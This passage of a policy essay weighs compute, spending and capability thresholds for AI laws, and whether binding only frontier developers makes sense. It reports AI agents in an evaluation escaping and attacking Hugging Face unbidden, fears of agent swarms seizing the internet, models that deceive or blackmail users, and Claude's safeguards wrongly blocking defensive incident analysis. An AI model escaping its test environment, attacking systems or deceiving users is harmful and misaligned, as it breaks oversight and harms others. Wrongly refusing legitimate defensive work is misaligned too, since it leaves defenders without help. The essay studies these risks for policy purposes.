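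ln(10) / ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years.

Distillation may get them there sooner, and so can merging existing models. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI combined open models into one that scored better than either original, with very little new training. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives this example. It also argues that banks generally still want to grow even when passing a certain size brings heavier rules, whereas AI companies already want to use less compute for a given result because compute costs money. A compute threshold gives them another reason to do so.

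A fixed compute threshold misses some models with dangerous abilities and also captures a growing number of ordinary ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts how many models will exceed such thresholds. It projects the total compute developers will use for training, then divides it among models of different sizes based on the pattern of earlier years. It forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶, with 90% confidence in each range. It also forecasts that each year will add more of these models than the last.

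These are models, not companies, and one company may account for several. Even so, a threshold that legislators chose to catch a handful of leading companies will probably catch many more by then. Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would catch 14 to 16 new models each year.

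A relative threshold fits Toner's frontier target, so it suits a law meant to give early warning. A fixed threshold is a poor fit for her other target, a given level of ability, unless regulators keep lowering it and accept that it will cover more and more harmless models.

The July FRONTIER Act focuses on frontier developers. Its regulator may raise the thresholds but never lower them. The bill also requires the regulator to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which is strange because such advances are the best argument for lowering the thresholds. If a small model turned out to be capable of causing a catastrophe, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover its developer.

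### What counts as training compute

Applying a threshold also requires an agreed way of counting. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several difficult cases. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, and it is unclear whether the lost work counts. A model might keep learning after release. A model above the threshold might also invent a better design for its successor, which could then need so little compute that it falls below the threshold.

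Artificial training data is the most practical of these problems. Suppose a model needs 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the main run and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, and its developer uses another 10²⁵ to have an older model write some of the training data. The FRONTIER Act counts the original run and later modifications but does not mention training data. Those two stages total 9.5 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold, but adding the data generation would bring the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶ and put the model over. The preamble to the EU's AI Act does count the generation of artificial data, so the EU and the US could reach different totals for the same model.

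Regulators can settle such questions by decree, and many technical laws depend on equally fussy definitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this but worry that the answers will become outdated quickly and differ between states, and that companies near the threshold will arrange their training to stay under it. This matters little for early warning as long as the leaders are far above the threshold, but it matters more for a company close to it, as a less wealthy rival probably would be.

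The AI researcher Joshua Achiam has said that the whole debate about compute wasted political attention, but it did push some legislators towards a different measure.

### Counting money instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause for a company-level trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They say the amount is only illustrative.

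This approach covers o1-mini, however little compute that model took, because OpenAI is over the limit and regulators can ask about everything it does. Some of the most serious risks also do not belong to any one model. A company might guard a valuable training method badly, fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems, or use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. The law could require the company to report at regular intervals whether it had found dangerous abilities in anything it was building or running. Legislators would then not need to define a "new model", which is hard when developers constantly modify old ones.

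The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of this idea. It uses money to assign companies to tiers, but the risk plan that a large developer must write applies to "each frontier model", meaning each one above 10²⁶ operations. A small but capable model from a very large company could therefore fall outside the plan. A law that followed Ball and Ramakrishnan more closely would cover such a model.

A company might try to evade regulation by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts have long looked through such arrangements in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. Their reply is convincing if the law is drafted carefully. The July FRONTIER Act adds up the revenue and spending of a company and its affiliates, but it defines an affiliate as an entity connected to another "through an intermediary".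 Read literally, this definition excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court might well reject that reading, and Congress could fix the definition with a few words.

A more serious weakness is that the July bill classes a developer as large only if it meets both a spending test and a revenue test. A research company with $3 billion from investors and nothing to sell would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would cover that company, possibly in its first year, because it counts planned spending, while the 36-month test counts only past spending.

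Spending is also a proxy, and a spending threshold may become outdated almost as quickly as a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that legislators would need to update it much less often, because companies change more slowly than models. That was a reasonable guess in 2025, but Anthropic alone now spends nearly ten times their annual figure of $1 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. Unless legislators keep raising the limit, it will probably soon cover many firms that are nowhere near the frontier. Spending would still reflect how many people and computers a company can put to work, which is some indication of who is likely to reach new capabilities first.

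Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a spending threshold also misses a small firm with a dangerous model. They suggest that separate rules with a lower threshold could cover the firms behind the leaders, if only a manageable number of them could build such a model. They doubt the number would stay manageable for long.

### Asking what the model can do

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether the law should depend on a system's actual risks instead of its cost and compute. This approach is appealing because the law could apply directly to models with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone break into a power grid.

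Dangerous abilities may emerge during training, though, when they are hardest to measure, so a law that waits for test results may start late. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look. This could do real damage, because governments currently rely on developers for much of what they know about these abilities.

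A rule could use expected ability instead. Before training, developers would have to predict what a model will be able to do, based on smaller versions and similar models elsewhere. Transformer notes that some versions of SB 1047 covered models with abilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. It calls such a clause "a bit of a fudge" but defends it on the grounds that AI changes too quickly for a perfect definition. The clause would cover some of the capable models that more efficient training keeps below the threshold. It also invites disputes over what a company should have expected, and the company will usually have the best evidence.

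The European Union combines a compute threshold with a capability test. Its law defines systemic risk by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and training compute above 10²⁵ floating-point operations only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and it can consider test results and how many businesses use the model. Designating models case by case is slower than applying a fixed threshold and gives officials a lot of discretion, but it lets the Commission act on a surprisingly capable model without waiting for new legislation, which the FRONTIER Act's regulator could not do.

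Specialised models need separate treatment under any of these approaches. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models that work with genetic sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. A threshold this low is easier to justify when it applies to one narrow and dangerous field.

### Three invented developers

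Some imaginary companies make the differences clearer. Atlas earns $30 billion and spends $40 billion on AI each year. Its newest model took 2 × 10²⁷ operations and $1 billion of compute.

Wren is a lean laboratory that publishes its model weights. Its model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations and cost $20 million. Wren has $40 million in annual revenue and spends $250 million a year on AI, or $750 million over 36 months.

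Finch sells software to hospitals. It downloaded a model that another company had trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations at a cost of $150 million, then used another 2 × 10²⁴ operations to adapt it. The resulting product earns $600 million a year. Finch spends $60 million a year on AI.

| Trigger | Atlas | Wren | Finch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | No |
| SB 1047 | Yes | No | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Yes, as a large developer | No | Probably not |
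| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, as a very large developer | No | Probably not |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, once the system has earned $500 million in a year | No | Possibly |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Yes | No | No |
| A test of ability | If the model is dangerous | If the model is dangerous | If the model is dangerous |

Every proposal would cover Atlas under any plausible method of counting. The premise that the law can identify frontier developers therefore looks sound for the companies now leading, and a crude threshold is good enough to identify them.

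Finch is harder to classify. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that adapts a model as its provider only if the adaptation takes more than about a third of the original training compute, and Finch used 1%. SB 1047 set its threshold for adapted models at 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million, and Finch is below that threshold too. The FRONTIER Act is less clear because it counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. Finch's product could therefore count as a frontier model, though the more natural reading is that Finch did not train it with that much compute. Even on the wider reading, Finch would be in the lowest tier because it spends far less than $1 billion. The Kill Switch Act might cover Finch as the operator of an expensive system, regardless of who paid to train it.

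Leaving Finch out makes sense if it only trained the model on hospital billing. If Finch had instead removed the model's refusals and published the result, the small amount of compute it used would not indicate how dangerous the model was.

Wren shows the main limit of the American approach. Suppose that two years ago Atlas built a model with a dangerous ability, using 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, Wren's 4 × 10²⁵ operations are now enough to produce the same ability. The American rules could have made Atlas give two years' warning, but they impose no requirements on Wren, which is about to put the ability on the internet.

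A lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover Wren, but about 15 months later another company could train an equally capable model with less compute than that. Kumar and Manning forecast that this threshold would cover well over a hundred models by the end of 2028. A capability test would cover Wren whatever its model cost, but the regulator would have to know about the model before Wren published it, and the American thresholds would not require Wren to tell them.

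## Whether it makes sense to bind only the leaders

Critics of concentrated regulation usually have a company like Wren in mind. If Wren can publish a model with an ability that the law made Atlas test for and guard, the law seems to have cost Atlas money without protecting anyone.

### The charge of incoherence

The objection is that such a law is inconsistent with what legislators believe. They believe an ability is dangerous enough to justify legal duties, and they expect other developers to offer it soon without safeguards. Yet they impose the duties only on the first developer to reach it, so the law burdens careful developers and leaves the danger in place.

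Although no law required it, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025 for more safety testing, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* DeepSeek and Alibaba then released similar models without comparable evaluations, which a law binding only OpenAI would not have prevented.

People with opposite aims object to binding only the leaders. Opponents of regulation conclude that the leaders should not be bound either. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who takes catastrophic risks from AI very seriously, argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no bill can deal with those risks, including cyber threats, if it also lets anyone publish any open model.

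Both sides assume the law is meant to keep the ability away from criminals for good, but it could aim only to delay them. Suppose free access to some hacking ability would cause $100 million of damage a month, and a second developer will publish an equivalent model five months after the first. Safeguards on the first model then prevent at most $500 million of damage. If defenders also use those months to make repairs that cut later damage by a quarter, they save another $600 million over the next two years. Attackers still do $1.8 billion of damage in those two years, so the critics are right that the danger remains. But the law may still be worth having, depending on what it costs and which safeguards the first developer would have adopted anyway.

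The charge is also weaker against laws with other aims. Some rules on leading developers are meant to keep the most advanced systems under control, and others to find out what is coming.

### Keeping control of the most advanced systems

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the leading developers to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Neither reason was that criminals might download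 a model.

The plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

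For this purpose it makes sense to bind only the leaders, because the danger comes from whichever system is most capable. danielms (2026) made this argument most directly that month, in the LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*. The post argued that current open-weight models are not intelligent enough, and can't work for long enough, to start improving themselves. Companies behind the frontier also lack the computing power to use them for this. The leaders' unreleased models are far ahead at AI research, and the gap is probably widening. Governments could therefore stop frontier development without banning open-weight models. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about computing power does not depend on that.

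An older objection to any regulation of development is that a model can't do harm until someone uses it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued this in 2023 and concluded that developing a model cannot be harmful. That is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face attack, in which agents taking part in an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into another company's systems. Howard could reply that running an evaluation is a kind of use, but a law on uses such as medicine or hiring would not have covered it.

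The harder objection, which Pilz and colleagues also raised, is that followers can build an equally dangerous system later. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* criticizes well-known scenarios for setting almost everything important inside one or two leading laboratories when powerful open models are already widely available.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones. If the leaders' systems are safe and the open ones are not, the safe systems have six months to warn people and plan, and they should still have the advantage afterwards. This argument depends heavily on the leaders' systems being safe, and Alexander says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, meaning how to make it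 reliably pursue what people intend. A six-month lead helps little if the leaders have not solved that problem.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. This is the main argument for regulating only the leaders, because they have the models the research requires, and a method that works could help every later developer. But it would not protect against a developer who declined to use it. The rules would have to extend to followers as they approached the dangerous level, and slowing the leaders would make this necessary sooner. Regulating only the leaders is therefore the right place to start, and may be enough for a while.

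### Misuse by people who want to do harm

The critics are mostly right about misuse of a particular ability. The level of capability it requires is fixed, so rules on the leaders can only delay the day when anyone can use it.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, doubts even the delay. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) responds to Amodei's old argument that nobody can revoke access to an open model. Krikorian points out that revoking access is contractual, so it affects only a company's own customers, and says the people Amodei fears were never customers.

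A rule that requires safeguards only from the leading developers can still stop some dangerous people while those developers keep their lead. In 2026 Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company banned and reported accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Some dangerous people evidently use the leaders' models, perhaps because those models are better.

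Once an open model has the same ability, Krikorian's point holds, and Atlas's safeguards don't constrain someone running Wren's model. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* points out that many open developers include few safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS that those they do include are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them.

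Rules on the leaders can also hinder defenders. After the July attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse what the intruding agents had done, but Claude's safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. The company turned to open-weight models instead. The Next Web reports that it used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, to review more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, similarly complains that open-source maintainers outside the leaders' special cyber-defence programmes can't find all the bugs they otherwise could, while motivated attackers can train open-weight models to find them.

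Such cases are a reason to give defenders early access, but they don't show that broad access always favours defence. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei, like Pilz and colleagues, worried that biology may favour the attacker, and he said that defence would take years at best. If so, a delay of a few months would accomplish very little unless governments also did something about the followers.

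Alexander nevertheless opposes spending political effort on that now. Alexander argues that governments hate preparing for disasters and overreact once the first one happens. Criminals with open models may do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, and then governments will restrict the models long before the internet collapses. Bioterrorism is more frightening, but most bioterrorists have been incompetent. AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come first and provoke a response. Alexander admits that attacks are so rare, and AI is advancing so fast, that there may be no small attack before a large one.

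Another problem with waiting is that a ban imposed after the first attack would stop the next model from spreading but leave the attackers with the one they had used. Alexander's willingness to wait is therefore easier to defend for cyber attacks, where defenders can keep repairing software, than for biological attacks, which could involve a virus with no vaccine.

### Warning everyone else

Atlas developed the dangerous ability first, so its report gives defenders the same warning whatever followers do. The law can therefore serve this purpose without covering Wren.

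In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). It launched GPT-6 Astra in September, so anyone responsible for a computer network had at least a couple of weeks' notice before the launch, and longer before anyone could publish an equivalent. OpenAI chose when to make the announcement, but a law could have set the date and required enough detail for defenders to act on.

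Incident reports work in a similar way. The Hugging Face attack showed every other AI developer, and many companies that don't develop AI, how a large group of agents can behave after escaping a test environment. Amodei told all frontier companies to act as though it had happened to them. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, compares such measures to the pedals and sensors of a car in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), where he discusses proposals by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, on how the United States should prepare for automated AI research. Clark thinks building these controls now would make it easier to change course or slow down in a crisis.

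Anthropic could report the biological misuse only because Claude runs on systems it oversees. Nobody can monitor private copies of open models this way, so reports like Anthropic's may be the best available evidence of what people are attempting with open models.

Reports from a few companies reveal little about an open model with an ability that the leaders never tested for, or about how easily users can strip its safeguards. A company also has reasons to describe its own model favorably. But it is still coherent to bind only the leaders, because the fixes people make in response to a report keep working after followers catch up.

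### Concentrated power and regulatory capture

Another objection is that rules on the leaders may strengthen the companies they bind through regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulation and uses it to protect established firms. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing the approval process for cheap generic drugs and making it so costly that no generics reach the market.

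*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) had already made a broader version of the case, in response to a white paper that proposed standards for developing frontier models, with licensing as one option. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than a computer or a pen, so the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model itself from the public and offer a restricted service. But people with the full model have much more power than people with the service, and they can use it to build the next one faster. Everyone who wants power will therefore try to steal the model, spend the roughly $100 million Howard thought it would take to train one, or get a job where they can control it. A licensing board that decided who could build the best models might become the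 most powerful group in the world.

Howard would regulate uses instead, and require anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it. His argument against licensing is serious, but it is much weaker against a duty to publish test results, because publishing them doesn't take models away from anyone and gives the public more information about what the companies have.

The dispute intensified again in July 2026. Kimi K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On July 24 a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to restrict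 open-weight models. By August 2 it had 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argues that closed models are not safe by default either, because intruders can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If everyone relies on a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open models let many teams look for weaknesses and give defenders tools comparable to the attackers'. The letter also defends distillation as a normal technique, but accepts that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

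Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". The investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, was not persuaded and accused Amodei of seeking regulations that only Anthropic could easily comply with. He also warned that a new agency would leave models waiting for approval while China carried on.

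Amodei's September proposals drew more of this criticism. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought every proposal benefited Anthropic. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the researcher Kristy Loke called the timing suspicious, because Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American ones on price. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warned against a "safety cartel". The critics, at least those who signed the July letter, have commercial interests too, so motives don't settle much. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs an open model, as the Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* observed, and OpenAI had itself accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

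### What the replies answer

Amodei's main reply is that concentrated rules exempt small firms. In an August post on X, Amodei said that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow frontier companies and help their smaller competitors, citing the size exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047 and a testing process that is stricter for frontier models. Pacing would likewise hold back the best models without restricting those catching up.

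This answers the claim that the rules would crush start-ups, as long as a law's threshold is high enough. But Amodei overstates one example, because SB 53's revenue test exempts smaller companies only from the law's heavier duties.

The other common reply is that the covered companies can afford to comply, since a firm spending billions of dollars on AI can pay for an audit. Kahn compares AI with restaurants, noting that San Francisco regulates sandwich shops and still has more than 3,000 restaurants. But Kahn concedes that big chains probably find compliance easier, because its cost doesn't rise in proportion to size. Among frontier developers, then, a fixed cost is hardest on the smallest firm above the threshold. The reply addresses the burden on the leaders but does little to address the burden on a newcomer that might compete with them.

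Neither reply addresses Howard's concern that a few companies will control very powerful technology. Amodei says AI concentrates power for reasons unrelated to regulation, mainly the computing power it needs. The rising cost of training supports his claim. If he is right, exempting small firms won't disperse much power, and the better argument for regulating the leaders is that someone should constrain them.

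Karpf doubts that outside evaluators would be independent. Bank supervisors work because the government requires them, whereas evaluators invited by an AI company would depend on its goodwill. Karpf has seen entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000, and expects that evaluators with the same skills and a fifth of the pay would soon apply for one. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at Enron. Karpf underplays Amodei's request that governments require evaluators at every frontier company. But a legal requirement doesn't determine who pays the evaluators or whether they can later join the company, so legislators would have to write rules on both.

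Amodei's November essay opposes having Congress broadly override state laws and presents its principles as a minimum, as Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This is evidence against the charge of capture, because large companies that want protection from regulation often ask Congress to override stricter state laws.

The charge is more convincing when the rules extend beyond the leaders. In his July statement, Amodei calls for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable ones. As start-ups' models improve, fewer will qualify for the exemption. Alexander says that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If a closed model fails the test, its developer can add safeguards on its own servers. Any user can remove safeguards from an open model, so failing the test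 might in practice prevent its developer from publishing it. Amodei mentions research on training methods that could make open models safer, and wants tests to decide the matter.

Legislators therefore face a trade-off between the two main objections. A law that binds only the leaders can be criticized as incoherent, at least on misuse. Extending it to everyone with a dangerous model fixes this but gives the leaders' competitors a real grievance. Legislators can reduce the problem by keeping the duties on the wider group few and tying them to demonstrated dangers, but they can't avoid it. Mowshowitz has found that many advocates of open models oppose even bills that would burden only the closed laboratories, because they fear what officials might later do with the powers.

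Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposes to end the leaders' advantage with a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, though not of models they keep for research. Gold thinks this would slow AI development, presumably because companies would earn less from each model. It would certainly spread access. It would also eliminate the time between a leader's release and wide availability, so defenders would have only whatever warning came before the release.

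### Developers outside the law's reach

Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models come from China. American law therefore covers most of the companies that reach a new ability first, but few of those likely to release it openly.

Congress could forbid American businesses to use Chinese models, a ban some officials were reportedly considering in July. This would probably do nothing about misuse because, as Amodei says, the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Techdirt (2026) adds that restrictions would leave the wider open ecosystem to build on tools from other countries. Hedlin would rather the United States made safer open-weight models a national priority. That could give ordinary users a better choice, but an attacker would still pick whichever model was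 most useful.

On paper, the European Union has gone further, because its AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is. A Chinese developer whose model poses systemic risk therefore has the same duties as an American one, even if the weights are open. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the market. These powers give Alibaba, which wants European customers, a real reason to comply. They matter much less to a laboratory with no business in Europe, and a withdrawal order does not delete copies of a model already downloaded in other countries.

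Export controls are the other obvious tool, and they had an unusual test in 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 the next day, citing the ban as evidence that customers can't rely on American models, and its share price rose by a third.

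The restriction was temporary, but it is about as close as a government has come to the situation that critics describe. The order was fully effective against models that a company could turn off, but it also helped to sell a model that nobody could turn off. It confirmed the July letter's warning about single points of failure. None of this is an argument against a duty to test or report, which would have left the models running.

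Khawam argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, though not on already published weights. Chips are the chokepoint most often proposed. Amodei wants to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to end large-scale distillation, which can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. These measures would also benefit his company, Anthropic, commercially. They are most useful against an authoritarian government that wants the most powerful systems, since those need the most chips. Amodei claims only an indirect benefit against misuse. A chip shortage can delay the first Chinese model with a dangerous ability, but it matters less as that ability takes fewer chips to develop.

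Anything more than postponement needs China's agreement. Amodei acknowledges that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it has as much to fear from them as anyone. Prospects for a joint slowdown looked poor in September. Trump rejected the idea, and *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". But Sacks oversimplifies when he assumes that China will accept no constraints. Kahn notes that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's. And during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can't stop a Chinese company from publishing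 a model, but either country could use it to warn the other.

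## What broader obligations would add

Legislators can also impose duties on people who will never train a leading model. These broad obligations include four quite different policies, though debates often treat them as a single alternative to regulating frontier developers. A law can bind every developer, however small. It can bind businesses that use AI in sensitive decisions, such as hiring. It can bind intermediaries, such as the websites that host models or the companies that make DNA to order. Or it can bind the makers and operators of systems that attackers might target. Only some of these policies are relevant to preparation time.

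### Every developer

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems as well as the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or performs a safety function in a medical device. Anyone who sells such a system has to manage its risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible, whatever the size of the company or the model. The rules target problems such as bias, inaccuracy and vulnerability to attack. A law on frontier developers would not cover many of these systems, because a program that sorts CVs may take very little compute to train.

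The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act classifies by use, such as hiring software, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The technical standards that would have told companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The duties on general-purpose models, which a single EU office supervises, had started on time in August 2025.

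Even after the new dates, a company that sold one unit of a system before the deadline may keep selling identical units without meeting the rules until it significantly changes the design. Developers bear the direct cost of compliance, which is hardest for small ones to bear. The regulation therefore lets every small or medium-sized company use a simpler quality-management system, an option the Act had reserved for the very smallest.

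A narrower duty on all developers can start much sooner. The same regulation bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. According to the timetable in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, those bans took effect on December 2, 2026, less than five months after the EU adopted them. People can make such images without a frontier model, so a law that covered only the leading developers would do little to prevent them.

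The bans cover systems built to produce the material, and any other system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Providers must anticipate common ways of bypassing those safeguards, but apparently not every "significant technical modification". The developer of an open-weight model is therefore probably not responsible for a stranger who retrains it. The stranger still breaks the law by using the retrained model to make such images, but enforcement depends on someone finding out, and nobody monitors a private copy.

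### Businesses that use AI

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on the use of AI in sensitive decisions, but it never took effect. Legislators spent two years and three sessions trying to amend it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). In May 2026 they replaced it with a law that dropped the original's risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* explains.

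The remaining obligations mostly give rights to the people affected by a decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) covers software that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, housing, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. A business has to tell people when they are dealing with such a system. If the decision goes against them, the business has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language. They can correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider. The developer has to document the software's intended uses and known limitations.

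Suppose a landlord's screening tool mixes up the records of two tenants with the same name and rejects the one with no debts. No test at a frontier laboratory would reveal this error, and the tool may not use a frontier model. The rejected tenant is best placed to notice the mistake, but only if someone tells them that software was involved.

The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled an October 26 hearing on the detailed rules, which left the attorney general about two months to finish them. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could also delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

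Enforcement looks weak. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the law, and until 2030 that office must first give a business 60 days to fix any curable violation. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that people cannot sue under the law and that many of the industries most likely to use such software are exempt.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based regulation can be more burdensome than rules on developers because it covers many more people and activities. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that might have required an impact assessment for a job advertisement on social media. Texas legislators stopped actively considering it in March 2025, but at least a dozen states had seen proposals with the same basic framework. Under the Texas bill, ordinary companies would have had to answer technical questions that AI researchers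 struggle with. Some would have given up on AI, and others would have left every decision about it to senior managers, even though the best uses often come from employees trying things out. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain from a general-purpose technology mainly by adopting it widely.

They add that all this effort would do little about catastrophes. If a model learned during training to deceive people, a bank that uses it would have almost no way to find out, and might even be the victim. Relying on rules for users makes little sense if the danger is a system that defrauds or blackmails them.

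This is a good argument against using such laws to prevent catastrophes, but many harms depend on where and how a model is used. The European Union notes that bias can come from the businesses that deploy a system as well as from its developer, and that tools that score applications for permits or licences can shut people out of public services. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly agree. They exclude narrow decision-making software from their proposal and accept that impact assessments might be reasonable when a bank or an insurer uses AI to judge loans or health claims.

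The disagreement is over how much paperwork to require, and from whom. Colorado moved a long way towards the critics' position. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that, before the change, many technology companies had warned that firms would avoid doing business in the state. A year or two under the new law should show whether notices and human review also deter businesses. Either way, rules like these do not give defenders more time before a hacking tool spreads, and their supporters' case doesn't depend on it.

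### Hosts, buyers and DNA suppliers

Intermediaries matter to whether regulation buys time because someone who wants to misuse an AI capability may have to go through them. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI*, a June 2026 commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, proposed legal duties for platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, through which many people get open-weight models. It argued that Europe already has most of the law it needs for developers but can't enforce it against a downloadable file. In 2025, Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours of deciding to act, but anyone could still download the model's weights.

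The proposal has not become a bill, and CEPS does not list specific duties. A law might require hosts to ask for test results before publishing a very capable model, or to remove one when a regulator orders it. Hosts would pay for the checks, and small developers might wait longer to publish. Limiting the checks to the most capable models would reduce both the expense and the delays.

Such a duty has to work before the first download, because nobody can recall the copies. A later takedown order would deter some casual users, but it would do little to stop a competent criminal or a foreign developer that posts the file on its own website.

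Cloud companies can better deal with copies because a large model needs a lot of hardware. A law could make them verify the identity of anyone who rents enough chips to run or retrain one. This would reach some people who already have the weights, but not those who own the hardware. Fewer people would need to rent as models became cheaper to run.

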